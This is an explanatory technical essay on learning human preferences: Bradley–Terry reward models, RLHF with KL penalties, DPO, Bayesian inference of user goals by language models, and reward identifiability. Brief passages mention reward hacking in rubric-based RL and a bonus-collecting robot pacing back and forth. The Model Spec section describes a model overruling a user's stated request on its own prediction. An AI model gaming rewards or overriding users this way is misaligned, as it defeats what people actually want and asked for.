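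Real counts rarely fit so neatly, and then we need the gradient. For answer A it is

gradient = (comparisons A won) − (comparisons the model expects A to win)

which has the same form as the gradient in maximum-entropy IRL. The fit is best when every answer's expected wins match its actual wins. Suppose A had beaten C by only 20 to 10, like the other two pairs. A then has 40 wins, B 30 and C 20, so by symmetry the gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C. Calling that gap s, we need 30σ(s) + 30σ(2s) = 40, which gives s ≈ 0.47. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 61% of the time, B beats C 61% of the time and A beats C 72% of the time. The raters split 67 to 33 on every pair, but no set of scores can reproduce that, because the gap from A to C has to be the sum of the other two.

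### What the model assumes about raters

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer to a prompt a single score, regardless of who is judging or what the alternative is. It therefore cannot represent lasting differences of taste between raters, or answers whose appeal depends on the alternative, such as a brief answer that seems curt only beside a friendly one.

In this model, only the difference between two answers' scores affects how likely a rater is to choose each one. The model therefore assumes that raters choose as consistently between two useless answers as between two excellent ones with the same gap in score, which is false for a rater who stops caring once both answers are bad. The size of the gap is also estimated from how often people choose each answer. If every rater prefers a flight that is one euro cheaper and otherwise identical, the fitted gap grows without limit, even though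 the raters care little about one euro.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer the strength of a preference, which the choice alone doesn't show, from how long the rater takes to decide. Quick choices often reflect strong preferences. Because some raters are slower than others, the method can rank response times separately for each rater. In simulations, it matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61–83% as much data.

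The model also treats judgements as independent given the rewards, so thirty judgements from one person who always favours the longer answer count as much as one judgement each from thirty people who reached the same view separately.

Finally, preferences must be transitive: if most raters prefer A to B and B to C, most must prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people violate this when different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose a traveller takes whichever of two flights is better on at least two of price, duration and number of stops:

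| | Price | Duration | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Flight 2 | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Flight 3 | Worst | Best | Middle |

She chooses flight 1 over flight 2, flight 2 over flight 3, and flight 3 over flight 1. Her rule is consistent, but no set of scores for the three flights can represent it.

### What training recovers when the assumptions fail

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the comparisons themselves, without assuming that hidden scores exist. For each pair of answers, the data contain some true probability p that one beats the other. They prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss finds the scores whose predictions q are closest to these probabilities. The distance for one pair is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

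p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is zero when q = p and grows as they separate. Training minimises its average over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Statisticians call the result a *projection* of the true probabilities onto the Bradley–Terry family.

The weighting can change the ranking even when raters' preferences stay the same. Suppose their preferences among the three Lisbon answers form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 20 to 10. Every answer wins 30 of its 60 comparisons, so the fitted scores are all equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Now suppose the developers show raters the pair A and C ten times as often, and C wins by 200 to 100. The best-fitting scores now rank C first, B second and A last, and the model predicts that B beats A 57% of the time, although two thirds of the raters still prefer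 A to B.

More data doesn't fix this. Pukdee and colleagues simulated raters who fit the Bradley–Terry model and raters who don't, set up so that the same Bradley–Terry scores fit both groups best. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned scores came close to those best-fitting scores in both cases. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the raters who fit the model and 6.6 points for those who didn't.

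The same paper gives a condition under which the model holds exactly. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the chosen answer comes from one distribution p₊ and the rejected answer from another, p₋, independently of each other. The chance of seeing y chosen and y′ rejected is then p₊(y)·p₋(y′), and the chance of the reverse is p₊(y′)·p₋(y). Dividing one by the other gives

[p₊(y)/p₋(y)] / [p₊(y′)/p₋(y′)]

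This is a ratio of two weights, as the Bradley–Terry model requires, and an answer's score is log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). Conversely, any preferences that fit the model could have come from some pair of distributions p₊ and p₋.

Developers sometimes meet the condition by design. Lambert describes building comparisons from a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". A model writes one poem with that constraint in its prompt and another without it, and the constrained poem counts as the winner. If the model writes the poems separately, Bradley–Terry fits these data perfectly. But the score then measures how much more likely a poem is to come from the constrained prompt than from the plain one, not how much anybody likes it. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a reward model has learned a human preference. If developers instead make the winning answer by editing the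 losing one, the two are no longer independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may not fit.

### How many comparisons it takes

Even when the model is right, two things determine how quickly training produces correct rankings. The *margin* is the true gap between two answers' scores. If it is larger than the error in the estimated gap, the reward model puts the answers in the right order. *Connectivity* measures how well the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter later. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare answers across the two pairs, and the answers share no features, even a million comparisons won't show whether A is better than C.

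To define connectivity for any kind of reward model, Pukdee and colleagues look for the two reward functions that the data can least tell apart. They take the average squared difference between the two functions' score gaps on the training pairs and divide it by how much the functions differ on the test answers. A connectivity of zero means that two functions can agree on every training comparison and still disagree about the answers that matter. The team then proves that, for any threshold k,

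share of pairs ranked correctly ≥ (share with margin at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

where complexity grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks as comparisons accumulate, typically with the square root of their number. By this worst-case bound, halving the margins would take about sixteen times as many comparisons to offset.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general-purpose requests from UltraFeedback, one of the four:

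| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, so they contain less information about the differences between ordinary helpful answers. SHP has the smallest margins, but it covers those differences better and does better on the test. However, the comparison includes only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model, not directly with people.

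Very small margins cause a further problem. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that a neural network can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss without ranking answers correctly. Suppose two answers are so similar that the network can separate their scores by at most 0.01. Ranking them correctly gives a loss of 0.688, while giving them equal scores gives 0.693, so getting the order right barely lowers the loss. The proof relies on near-identical answers, where a wrong order usually does little harm. Mohri and Zhong propose requiring a minimum gap between the answers' scores that grows with their difference in meaning.

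### From rewards to a trained language model

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why training a language model only to maximise its reward goes wrong even with a perfect reward function. The best policy would give the single top-scoring answer every time, losing the original model's variety. With an imperfect reward model, the language model would also drift towards unfamiliar kinds of answers, where the scores are less reliable.

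Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* π₀, usually the language model as it stood after the first step of RLHF. For a single prompt, they look for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − τ·KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sums run over all possible answers, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has an exact formula:

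π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = τ·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + τ·log Z

Substituting this into J(π) makes the π₀ terms cancel and leaves

J(π) = τ·log Z − τ·KL(π‖π*)

The policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π = π*.

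Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, and the reward model has learned the weights 4, 2 and 1 from our first set of counts. The best policy then depends on τ:

| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 35% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |

At τ = 1, the raters' favourite answer is still not the most common one, because the reference policy produced it so rarely. At τ = 0.1, the answers have almost no variety left.

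### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/τ) as the likelihood, which makes the trained policy the posterior. The reference policy favours C over A by 6 to 1, and raters favour A over C by 4 to 1, so at τ = 1 the trained policy favours C over A by 6 to 4.

But unlike the posterior in Bayesian IRL, which is over goals, this one is over answers. The RLHF formula takes the reward function as given and gives the probability of each answer, assuming that a good answer is one with a high reward. If a language model answers A 25% of the time, that 25% isn't a degree of belief about what the user wants.

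Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of this reading is that it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Reinforcement learning is one method, but a developer could also leave the language model unchanged, generate several answers and discard the unacceptable ones. A bad result may then mean either that the target was wrong or that training didn't reach it. They admit that their account doesn't explain some regularities in real training runs and gives developers little help in choosing settings such as τ. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that, in practice, the explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

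### Direct preference optimisation

If a reward function determines the best policy, the best policy should also reveal the reward function. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this to skip the separate reward model. They start from the equation above that expresses the reward in terms of π* and π₀. The term τ·log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. That is convenient, because computing Z would require summing over every possible answer. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

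loss = −average of log σ(τ·log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − τ·log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)))

This formula contains only the probabilities that the two language models assign to the answers, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). At the start, π equals π₀, so the formula predicts 50% for every comparison. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a larger adjustment where the current prediction is more wrong. In our example, with τ = 1 and all three answers compared, DPO would reach 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% without computing the weights 4, 2 and 1.

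Rafailov and colleagues prove that this shortcut doesn't restrict which preferences the method can represent. Two reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy if they differ by the same amount for every response to a given prompt. DPO can represent one function from each group of functions that are equivalent in this way. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat standard RLHF at summarising texts and answering single questions.

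The equivalence holds only at the optimum, and training on finite data may not reach it. If one rater compares A with C and picks A, the DPO loss keeps falling as C's probability shrinks towards zero, however large τ is. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL penalty only at the optimum, while ordinary RLHF applies it throughout training, which they see as a reason DPO overfits more easily. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating and scoring new ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model can be better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions are doubtful.

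### One estimate and no error bars

Maximum likelihood produces one reward function and no measure of how sure we should be of it. If A beats B by 2 to 1, by 20 to 10 or by 2,000 to 1,000, the fitted gap is the same 0.69. The evidence is very different, as approximate 95% intervals show:

| Result | Fitted chance that A beats B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 67% | 15% to 96% |
| 20–10 | 67% | 48% to 81% |
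| 2,000–1,000 | 67% | 65% to 68% |

The standard pipeline passes on a single reward function that fits the data well, without computing the mean of a posterior over reward functions. That mean would give the same best policy as the full posterior, because the objective J depends on the reward only through an average. Ramachandran and Amir showed a similar result for Bayesian IRL. For answers unlike any that raters saw, many functions with very different scores may fit equally well. Reinforcement learning then favours high-scoring answers, including those that the reward model overrates. A system with only a single estimate also can't determine when asking the user a question would be worthwhile.

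Statisticians have long known how to calculate such intervals for a fixed list of competitors, as in a chess league. But a reward model has to score new answers to new prompts, and developers often choose the next comparisons based on earlier results. Liu and colleagues say that how to measure uncertainty validly under these conditions is largely an open problem.

### How much current training still depends on human comparisons

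RLHF made ChatGPT possible, but Lambert now describes it as one part of a longer process, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. People still compare answers, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the company pays workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It doesn't specify how much of the training signal comes from them.

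Many of the comparisons now come from other language models. A small contract for human comparisons can cost about half a million dollars, and Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. The balance between human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models is not public. The mathematics doesn't change when an AI judge replaces a human rater, but the reward model then estimates the judge's preferences, which may differ from what people want.

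In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. There is then no hidden reward to infer from noisy choices, and according to Liu and colleagues, the main statistical difficulty is finding the rare answers that pass. They see such checks as a complement to RLHF, because a test can't measure tone or helpfulness. Someone also has to decide what to check, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to verify correctness doesn't determine how much to reward it relative to style or length.

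For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one, combining the results into a score. A rubric makes the objective easier to inspect, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that it is still a stand-in for what people want. Rubric-based scoring can also be trained on comparisons. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the rubric and another applies it, and both learn from how well the resulting verdicts match a dataset of pairwise preferences.

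## Where does the prior come from, and do language models update it correctly?

A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons by many people. An assistant serving one user may have only three or four of her choices to learn from, so its conclusions depend much more on the prior.

### What a wrong prior costs

In the travel example, each cheap booking multiplies the odds that the user is price-minded by 7.4. The lower the program's starting probability, the longer the run of cheap bookings it needs before it considers her more likely price-minded than not:

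| Prior probability that she is price-minded | Cheap bookings in a row needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 1% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 4 |
| One in a million | 7 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

If a prior is a thousand times too small, a program needs only three or four extra bookings to make up for it. That hardly matters when the program has years of data, but with only five bookings it could still be wrong.

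If a goal has probability zero, Bayesian updating can never raise it, whether the designer left the goal off the list of possibilities or the likelihood ruled it out later. Qiu and colleagues built an exact Bayesian program to compare with language models. After each choice, it keeps only the goals under which the chosen flight was the best available. This does no harm with their simulated users, who always take the best flight. But if a real user clicked on the wrong flight once, the program could eliminate her true goal.

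### Uniform priors and knowledge of people

Researchers often choose the features by hand and give every combination of weights the same probability. Qiu and colleagues chose four features, which give 624 possible users, and Lin and colleagues used eight, which give 390,625.

A uniform prior over the 624 users implies a strange population, in which two in five prefer expensive flights and two in five prefer long ones, even though the prior sounds neutral. The prior also depends on how the designer divides up the list of users. If the list has separate entries for price-minded users with and without luggage, but only one for time-minded users, a uniform prior gives a new user a two-thirds chance of being price-minded.

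A designer could instead favour simpler goals, an option the next section discusses, or get the prior from a language model, which has learned from text what people usually want. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in this way for a helper that watches someone doing household tasks, guesses their goal and joins in. It trains a small language model to propose several possible goals with probabilities, and rewards it when those goals make the person's actions likely. On its own, this reward favours goals that are too broad. For example, a goal that involves every object in the kitchen would explain why someone picks up a plate, but it would also explain almost any other action. A second language model therefore rates how plausible each goal is, and that rating serves as the prior.

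With this prior, the helper sped up the tasks by 19.1%, compared with 17.0% without it. Letting the model propose only one goal at a time reduced the speedup to 10.3%, so in this test, considering several goals mattered more than having a good prior.

General knowledge about people can also mislead a model. Van Steenkiste and Linzen point out in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that language models without special training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. That is a reasonable first guess, but the model should revise it once a user keeps choosing expensive flights.

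### What the user's words add

A user who asks for "the JetBlue flight" reveals more than which flight to book. Lin and colleagues express this as a likelihood. They assume that a speaker wants the right flight now, but also wants to describe her preferences so that the assistant can choose well later. The probability that a user with goal θ says u is

P(u | θ) = α·P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α)·P_reward(u | θ)

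For P_action, she decides which flight she wants and then finds words that identify it. For P_reward, she describes her goal regardless of the flights on offer. The researchers set α, the weight she puts on the current booking, to 0.5.

Suppose the cheap flight leaves at 6 a.m., and a user who wants it is equally likely to call it "the cheap one" or "the 6 a.m. one". Suppose also that a price-minded user describing her goal would say "the cheap one" 80% of the time and a time-minded user 2% of the time, while either would say "the 6 a.m. one" 9% of the time. With equal priors:

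| Words | Probability if price-minded | Probability if time-minded | Posterior for price-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cheap one" | 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.62 | 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.04 | 94% |
| "The 6 a.m. one" | 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.265 | 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.075 | 78% |

A program that considered only which flight she asked for would arrive at 88% in both cases.

To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired up online workers. In each pair, one worker received a made-up set of preferences and described the flights she wanted, and the other tried to book them. The researchers then checked how often the model could use the preferences it inferred from her words to pick the right flight from new sets of three. Using only the flights she referred to, the model was right 52.8% of the time. Treating her words only as descriptions of her preferences gave 57.8%, and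 combining the two gave 59.1%. A program that knew three of the eight preference weights exactly and nothing about the others would score 60.2%.

The words helped most at the beginning, because people tend to mention their strongest preferences and then repeat themselves. Each new flight they ask for, by contrast, provides some evidence about every feature. The test used the 91 games in which the pairs communicated best, so ordinary users may be harder to understand.

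### Features and questions from a language model

Lin and colleagues had to choose the eight features themselves. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose them instead. Its system, OPEN, learns which news articles a person would like to read. GPT-4 lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The prior for each feature's weight is a normal distribution centred on zero, with a wider spread for features that GPT-4 ranked higher. A high rank for science therefore means that readers are likely to differ widely about it, not that they are likely to enjoy it.

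An explicit Bayesian learner then chooses between possible questions, each of which offers two kinds of article with two of the ten features each. It picks the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the average amount by which the answer will reduce the entropy of its beliefs. In the travel example, equal priors have an entropy of 1 bit. After one booking of either kind, the entropy is 0.53 bits, so watching the user choose has an expected gain of 0.47 bits. A question that both kinds of user would answer in the same way has a gain of zero. This measure ignores the time a question takes the user, which a later section covers. GPT-4 turns the chosen question into ordinary English and adds an example of each kind of article.

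The posterior over ten weights has no simple formula, so OPEN approximates it with a *particle filter*, a large sample of imaginary users called personas, each with their own ten weights. After every answer, the learner

1. weights each persona by the Bradley–Terry probability that this persona would have given the same answer,
2. fits a normal distribution to the weighted personas, and
3. draws a new set of personas from that distribution.

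Suppose there are four personas, whose weights for science are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the user prefers a science article to one that is otherwise the same. The personas would have given that answer with probabilities of 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. Counting each persona in proportion to its probability raises the average weight from 0.5 to 0.93 and lowers the standard deviation from 1.12 to 1.01. The system draws the next personas from a normal distribution with this new mean and standard deviation, so they can have weights that none of the first four had. But if GPT-4 left out a feature at the start, no persona has a weight for it, and the user's answers can't add one. Handa and colleagues list the fixed set of features as one of the system's limitations.

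They tested several versions of the system, each on about 40 people, by having it predict which of two *New York Times* articles a participant would prefer. Given the same questions and answers, the Bayesian learner predicted people's preferences better than GPT-4. It also learned more from its own questions than from comparisons GPT-4 generated. The results were worse when participants had to interpret the raw feature lists without GPT-4's translation. GPT-4 was useful for working out what might matter to readers and for talking to them, but less useful for keeping track of what a particular reader wanted.

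### Five rounds with 624 simulated users

Qiu and colleagues measured how well language models keep track of a user's preferences. In each of five rounds, the assistant saw three flights, recommended one, and then learned which one the simulated user preferred. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers. The exact Bayesian program started from a uniform prior, averaged the reward functions that were still possible, and recommended the flight with the highest average reward.

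| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would score 33%. Even the exact program was wrong 19% of the time, because five choices usually leave several reward functions possible. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, did no better after five rounds than after one. Giving models 30 rounds, asking them to reason step by step, or describing the flights in numbers made no meaningful difference.

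The comparison slightly favours the exact program, because its uniform prior matched the simulated population. A language model whose prior is that people like cheap, short flights starts at a disadvantage, since two users in five prefer expensive ones. That can explain a poor start, but a model that updated properly would have overcome the disadvantage as the choices came in, and most of these models barely improved.

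### Why guesses teach better than right answers

The researchers then trained three small models on 6,240 example conversations. In one version of the examples, the assistant recommended the user's preferred flight every time. In the other, it made the exact Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong, especially in early rounds. The models learned more from the program's guesses:

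| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that training on the guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain and to revise its beliefs as evidence arrives. The travel example shows how this could work. After one cheap booking, the best recommendation is the cheap flight, but the user will book the fast one 21% of the time. If the model is trained on right answers, the assistant in its training data therefore recommends the fast flight in about a fifth of these conversations, with nothing in the history to explain why. The Bayesian guess is the cheap flight every time, which makes the link between the evidence and the recommendation much easier to learn.

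With unlimited data, the inconsistencies in the right answers would average out, leaving the correct probabilities. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more conversations, so random variation in the answers may not be the whole explanation.

The training also carried over to other tasks. After training on Bayesian guesses about flights, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at recommending real products in a simulated web shop. After training on correct answers about flights, its accuracy reached only 53% and 61%, respectively.

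### Real users

Qiu and colleagues also asked 500 people to state their preferences about flights and then choose one flight from each of five sets of three. Here the untrained language models did well from the start, which the researchers attribute to people's predictable tastes, such as a liking for low fares. The models didn't improve as they saw more choices, so they had a useful prior but did not update it.

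The models trained on Bayesian guesses improved from round to round and were more accurate than the exact Bayesian program. Qiu and colleagues see this as a sign that language models handle inconsistent choices better. The result isn't evidence against Bayes' rule, though, because the exact program's likelihood assumes that people always choose what they prefer, and the participants' choices often contradicted their stated preferences. A softmax likelihood would have let the program recover from an inconsistent choice.

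### Beliefs inside the model

Good recommendations don't prove that a model has accurate beliefs about its user, so Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internal workings of the two trained versions of Gemma in an October 2026 follow-up. The version trained on guesses agreed with the exact program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. When the guess-trained version was wrong, it also leaned more clearly towards the program's second choice.

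The team then used *probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the activity inside a network. From about layer 15 of 42 onwards, probes could recover much of the exact program's belief about the user. The beliefs recovered from the guess-trained version were closer to the program's, with a KL divergence of 0.25, compared with 0.40 before the last round.

But a network can contain information that plays no part in its answers. To test whether the beliefs affected the recommendations, the researchers recorded the network's average activity in conversations with users who had a clear preference, such as for low prices, and mixed it into the network during other conversations. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied a different flight and stayed the same when it didn't. A model unaffected by the change would score 50%. The guess-trained version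 scored 77% and the answer-trained version 52%. Giving the answer-trained version the other model's beliefs raised its score to 61%, so better beliefs account for only part of the difference.

Finally, Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the beliefs recovered by the probes into the exact program's rule for choosing a flight. This raised the guess-trained version's agreement with the exact program only from 84% to 86%, but raised the answer-trained version's from 69% to 78%. The answer-trained version therefore contains information about the user that it does not use. They conclude that the guess-trained version is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, and that most of its remaining errors come from the beliefs themselves. But they say it uses those beliefs only partially, because the intervention on its activations worked only when it covered many positions and several layers at once, and even then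 not reliably.

### More recent models

The models in these two studies are small or superseded, so their scores are weak evidence about today's leading systems. Zhang and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, as helpers that had to infer a person's goal while the person was still pursuing it. In a simple grid world, neither saved the person any time, because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up. In the household tasks, the speedup was 9.4% with GPT-5.2 and 17.7% with Gemini-3-Flash. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, it rose from 2.3% to 19.1% after the MindZero training.

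Because the helper had to act in real time, the researchers used versions of the large models that don't reason at length before answering, which may have hurt their performance. In a trial with 12 people, Gemini-3-Flash achieved a speedup of 23.4% and the trained Qwen3-4B achieved 19.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Instructions as evidence in OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers also give their models written guidance on how to infer what users want. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should understand people's intentions and values, not only interpret specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use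 conversations, memories and other context to understand what the user intends and prefers.

In Bayesian terms, the memories help to form the prior, and the instruction is new evidence. The Spec also limits the prior's influence. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the rule as saying that a model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of her request. Suppose a user has booked ten cheap flights and now asks for the fast one. A program that treated the request as one more noisy choice would still infer with near certainty that she prefers low prices, and might book the cheap flight. Under the Spec, it should book the fast flight she asked for.

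The Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can warn her, ask her about it and help her think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Even if it is very confident in that prediction, it shouldn't overrule her.

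It is harder to decide how confident a model should be before it interrupts, and how to weigh an ambiguous request against a long history. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

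## What can behaviour never reveal about a person's goals?

An assistant can learn whether its user cares more about price or time if it sees enough of her bookings. It could not answer some other questions about her goals even if it watched her forever. To find these questions, theorists assume unlimited data, so that the assistant knows exactly how often she takes each action in each situation. Her reward function is *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits this data. Usually many others fit too, and her reward function is only *partially identifiable*. The set of all reward functions that fit is the *feasible reward set*.

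### Origin and scale

A user who values the cheap flight at 2 and the fast one at 0 makes the same choices as one who values them at 102 and 100, because the softmax formula depends only on differences. A user's choices between the two flights therefore can't show whether she enjoys flying or finds both flights miserable. The program doesn't need that information to choose between them. To decide whether to book a flight at all, it would need to compare flying with staying at home, but it could learn how she values each from whether she travels.

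When plans can differ in length, adding a constant to every reward can change which plan is preferred. Suppose a direct flight is worth 6 and a two-leg route is worth 2 + 3 = 5. Adding 5 to each leg makes the direct flight worth 11 and the two-leg route worth 15, which reverses the preference. Theorists usually avoid this by studying decision problems that never end. With a discount factor γ, adding a constant c to every reward then raises the value of every plan by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking stays the same.

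Behaviour also can't reveal the scale of the rewards, because the softmax formula contains only the product of β and the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the user is Boltzmann-rational and the data are unlimited, a program that assumes the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly for the environment in which it observed her. But the scale matters when the program must compare her gain with something measured in other units, such as another person's gain.

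### Potential shaping

Suppose a user regularly flies to the same city and changes planes at either M or N. The route via M is worth 0 to her on the first leg and 10 on the second, while the route via N is worth 4 on each leg. Without discounting, the totals are 10 and 8, so at β = 1 she goes via M 88% of the time.

Now imagine a second reward function that pays her an extra 6 for arriving at M and takes the 6 back when she leaves:

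| | First leg | Second leg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Via M, true reward | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Via M, altered reward | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Via N, either reward | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Both functions predict that she goes via M 88% of the time, so no record of these trips can tell them apart.

The general form of this change is *potential shaping*. We give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and alter the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

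R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ(M) = 6, every other potential is 0, and γ = 1. Along any path, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potentials between the first and last states are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains if the final potential is zero or discounting shrinks it to zero. Every plan that starts from s₀ therefore changes in value by the same amount. The long-run values of all the actions in a state also shift by the same amount, so a softmax over them stays the same.

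Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced the idea in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* for a different purpose. Designers often give a machine extra rewards for partial progress so that it learns faster, and they asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They proved that potential shaping always does. Unless we know more about the environment, any other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make the machine prefer a worse policy. For example, a robot that earns a bonus for each step towards its goal, with no equal penalty for stepping away, can collect bonuses by walking back and forth.

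Potential shaping lets a designer add hints safely, but the same freedom is a problem for a program that infers goals as soon as circumstances change. Suppose a strike cancels all the second legs, so that journeys now end at M or N. Under the true reward, M is worth 0 and N is worth 4, so the user would rather go to N. Under the shaped reward, M is worth 6 and N is worth 4. An assistant that had learned the shaped function would send her to M, where her true reward is 4 lower than at N. This happens because the shaped function adds 6 when she reaches M and subtracts it only when she leaves, and her journey now ends there.

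### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same. For Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy behaviour, these are potential shaping, what they call *S′-redistribution*, and combinations of the two. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same.

Suppose an airline lands on time 80% of the time. One reward function gives 10 for landing on time and 0 for landing late, an average of 8. Another gives 5 for landing on time and 20 for landing late, which also averages 8. A user with either function prefers this airline to a train worth 7. If the airline's punctuality drops to 50%, the flight averages 5 under the first function and 12.5 under the second. A user with the first function would then prefer the train, while a user with the second would prefer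 the airline even more. Behaviour also can't reveal the rewards for events that can't happen in the observed environment, since those rewards never enter an average.

Behaviour reveals even less about a person's goals if she always acts optimally. A user who always books the cheap flight shows that it is her favourite, but not how she ranks the others or how much worse they are. We can assign any long-run value to each state and still explain her choices, by setting rewards so that her actions achieve those values and every other action falls short. Under these models, a user who sometimes takes the second-best option reveals more about her goals than one who never does, because how often she takes it shows how close the options are.

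None of this matters if the program uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it. If the behaviour is Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy, every reward function that fits it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Functions that fit optimal behaviour have the same best policies as the true one, but may rank the rest differently.

The guarantee no longer holds in a new environment. Skalse and Abate measure the disagreement between two reward functions as a distance from 0 to 1, which limits how much regret optimising one can cause by the standards of the other. They prove that if the transition probabilities differ at all, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well are at distance 1 in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor differs, except in environments where actions never affect what happens next.

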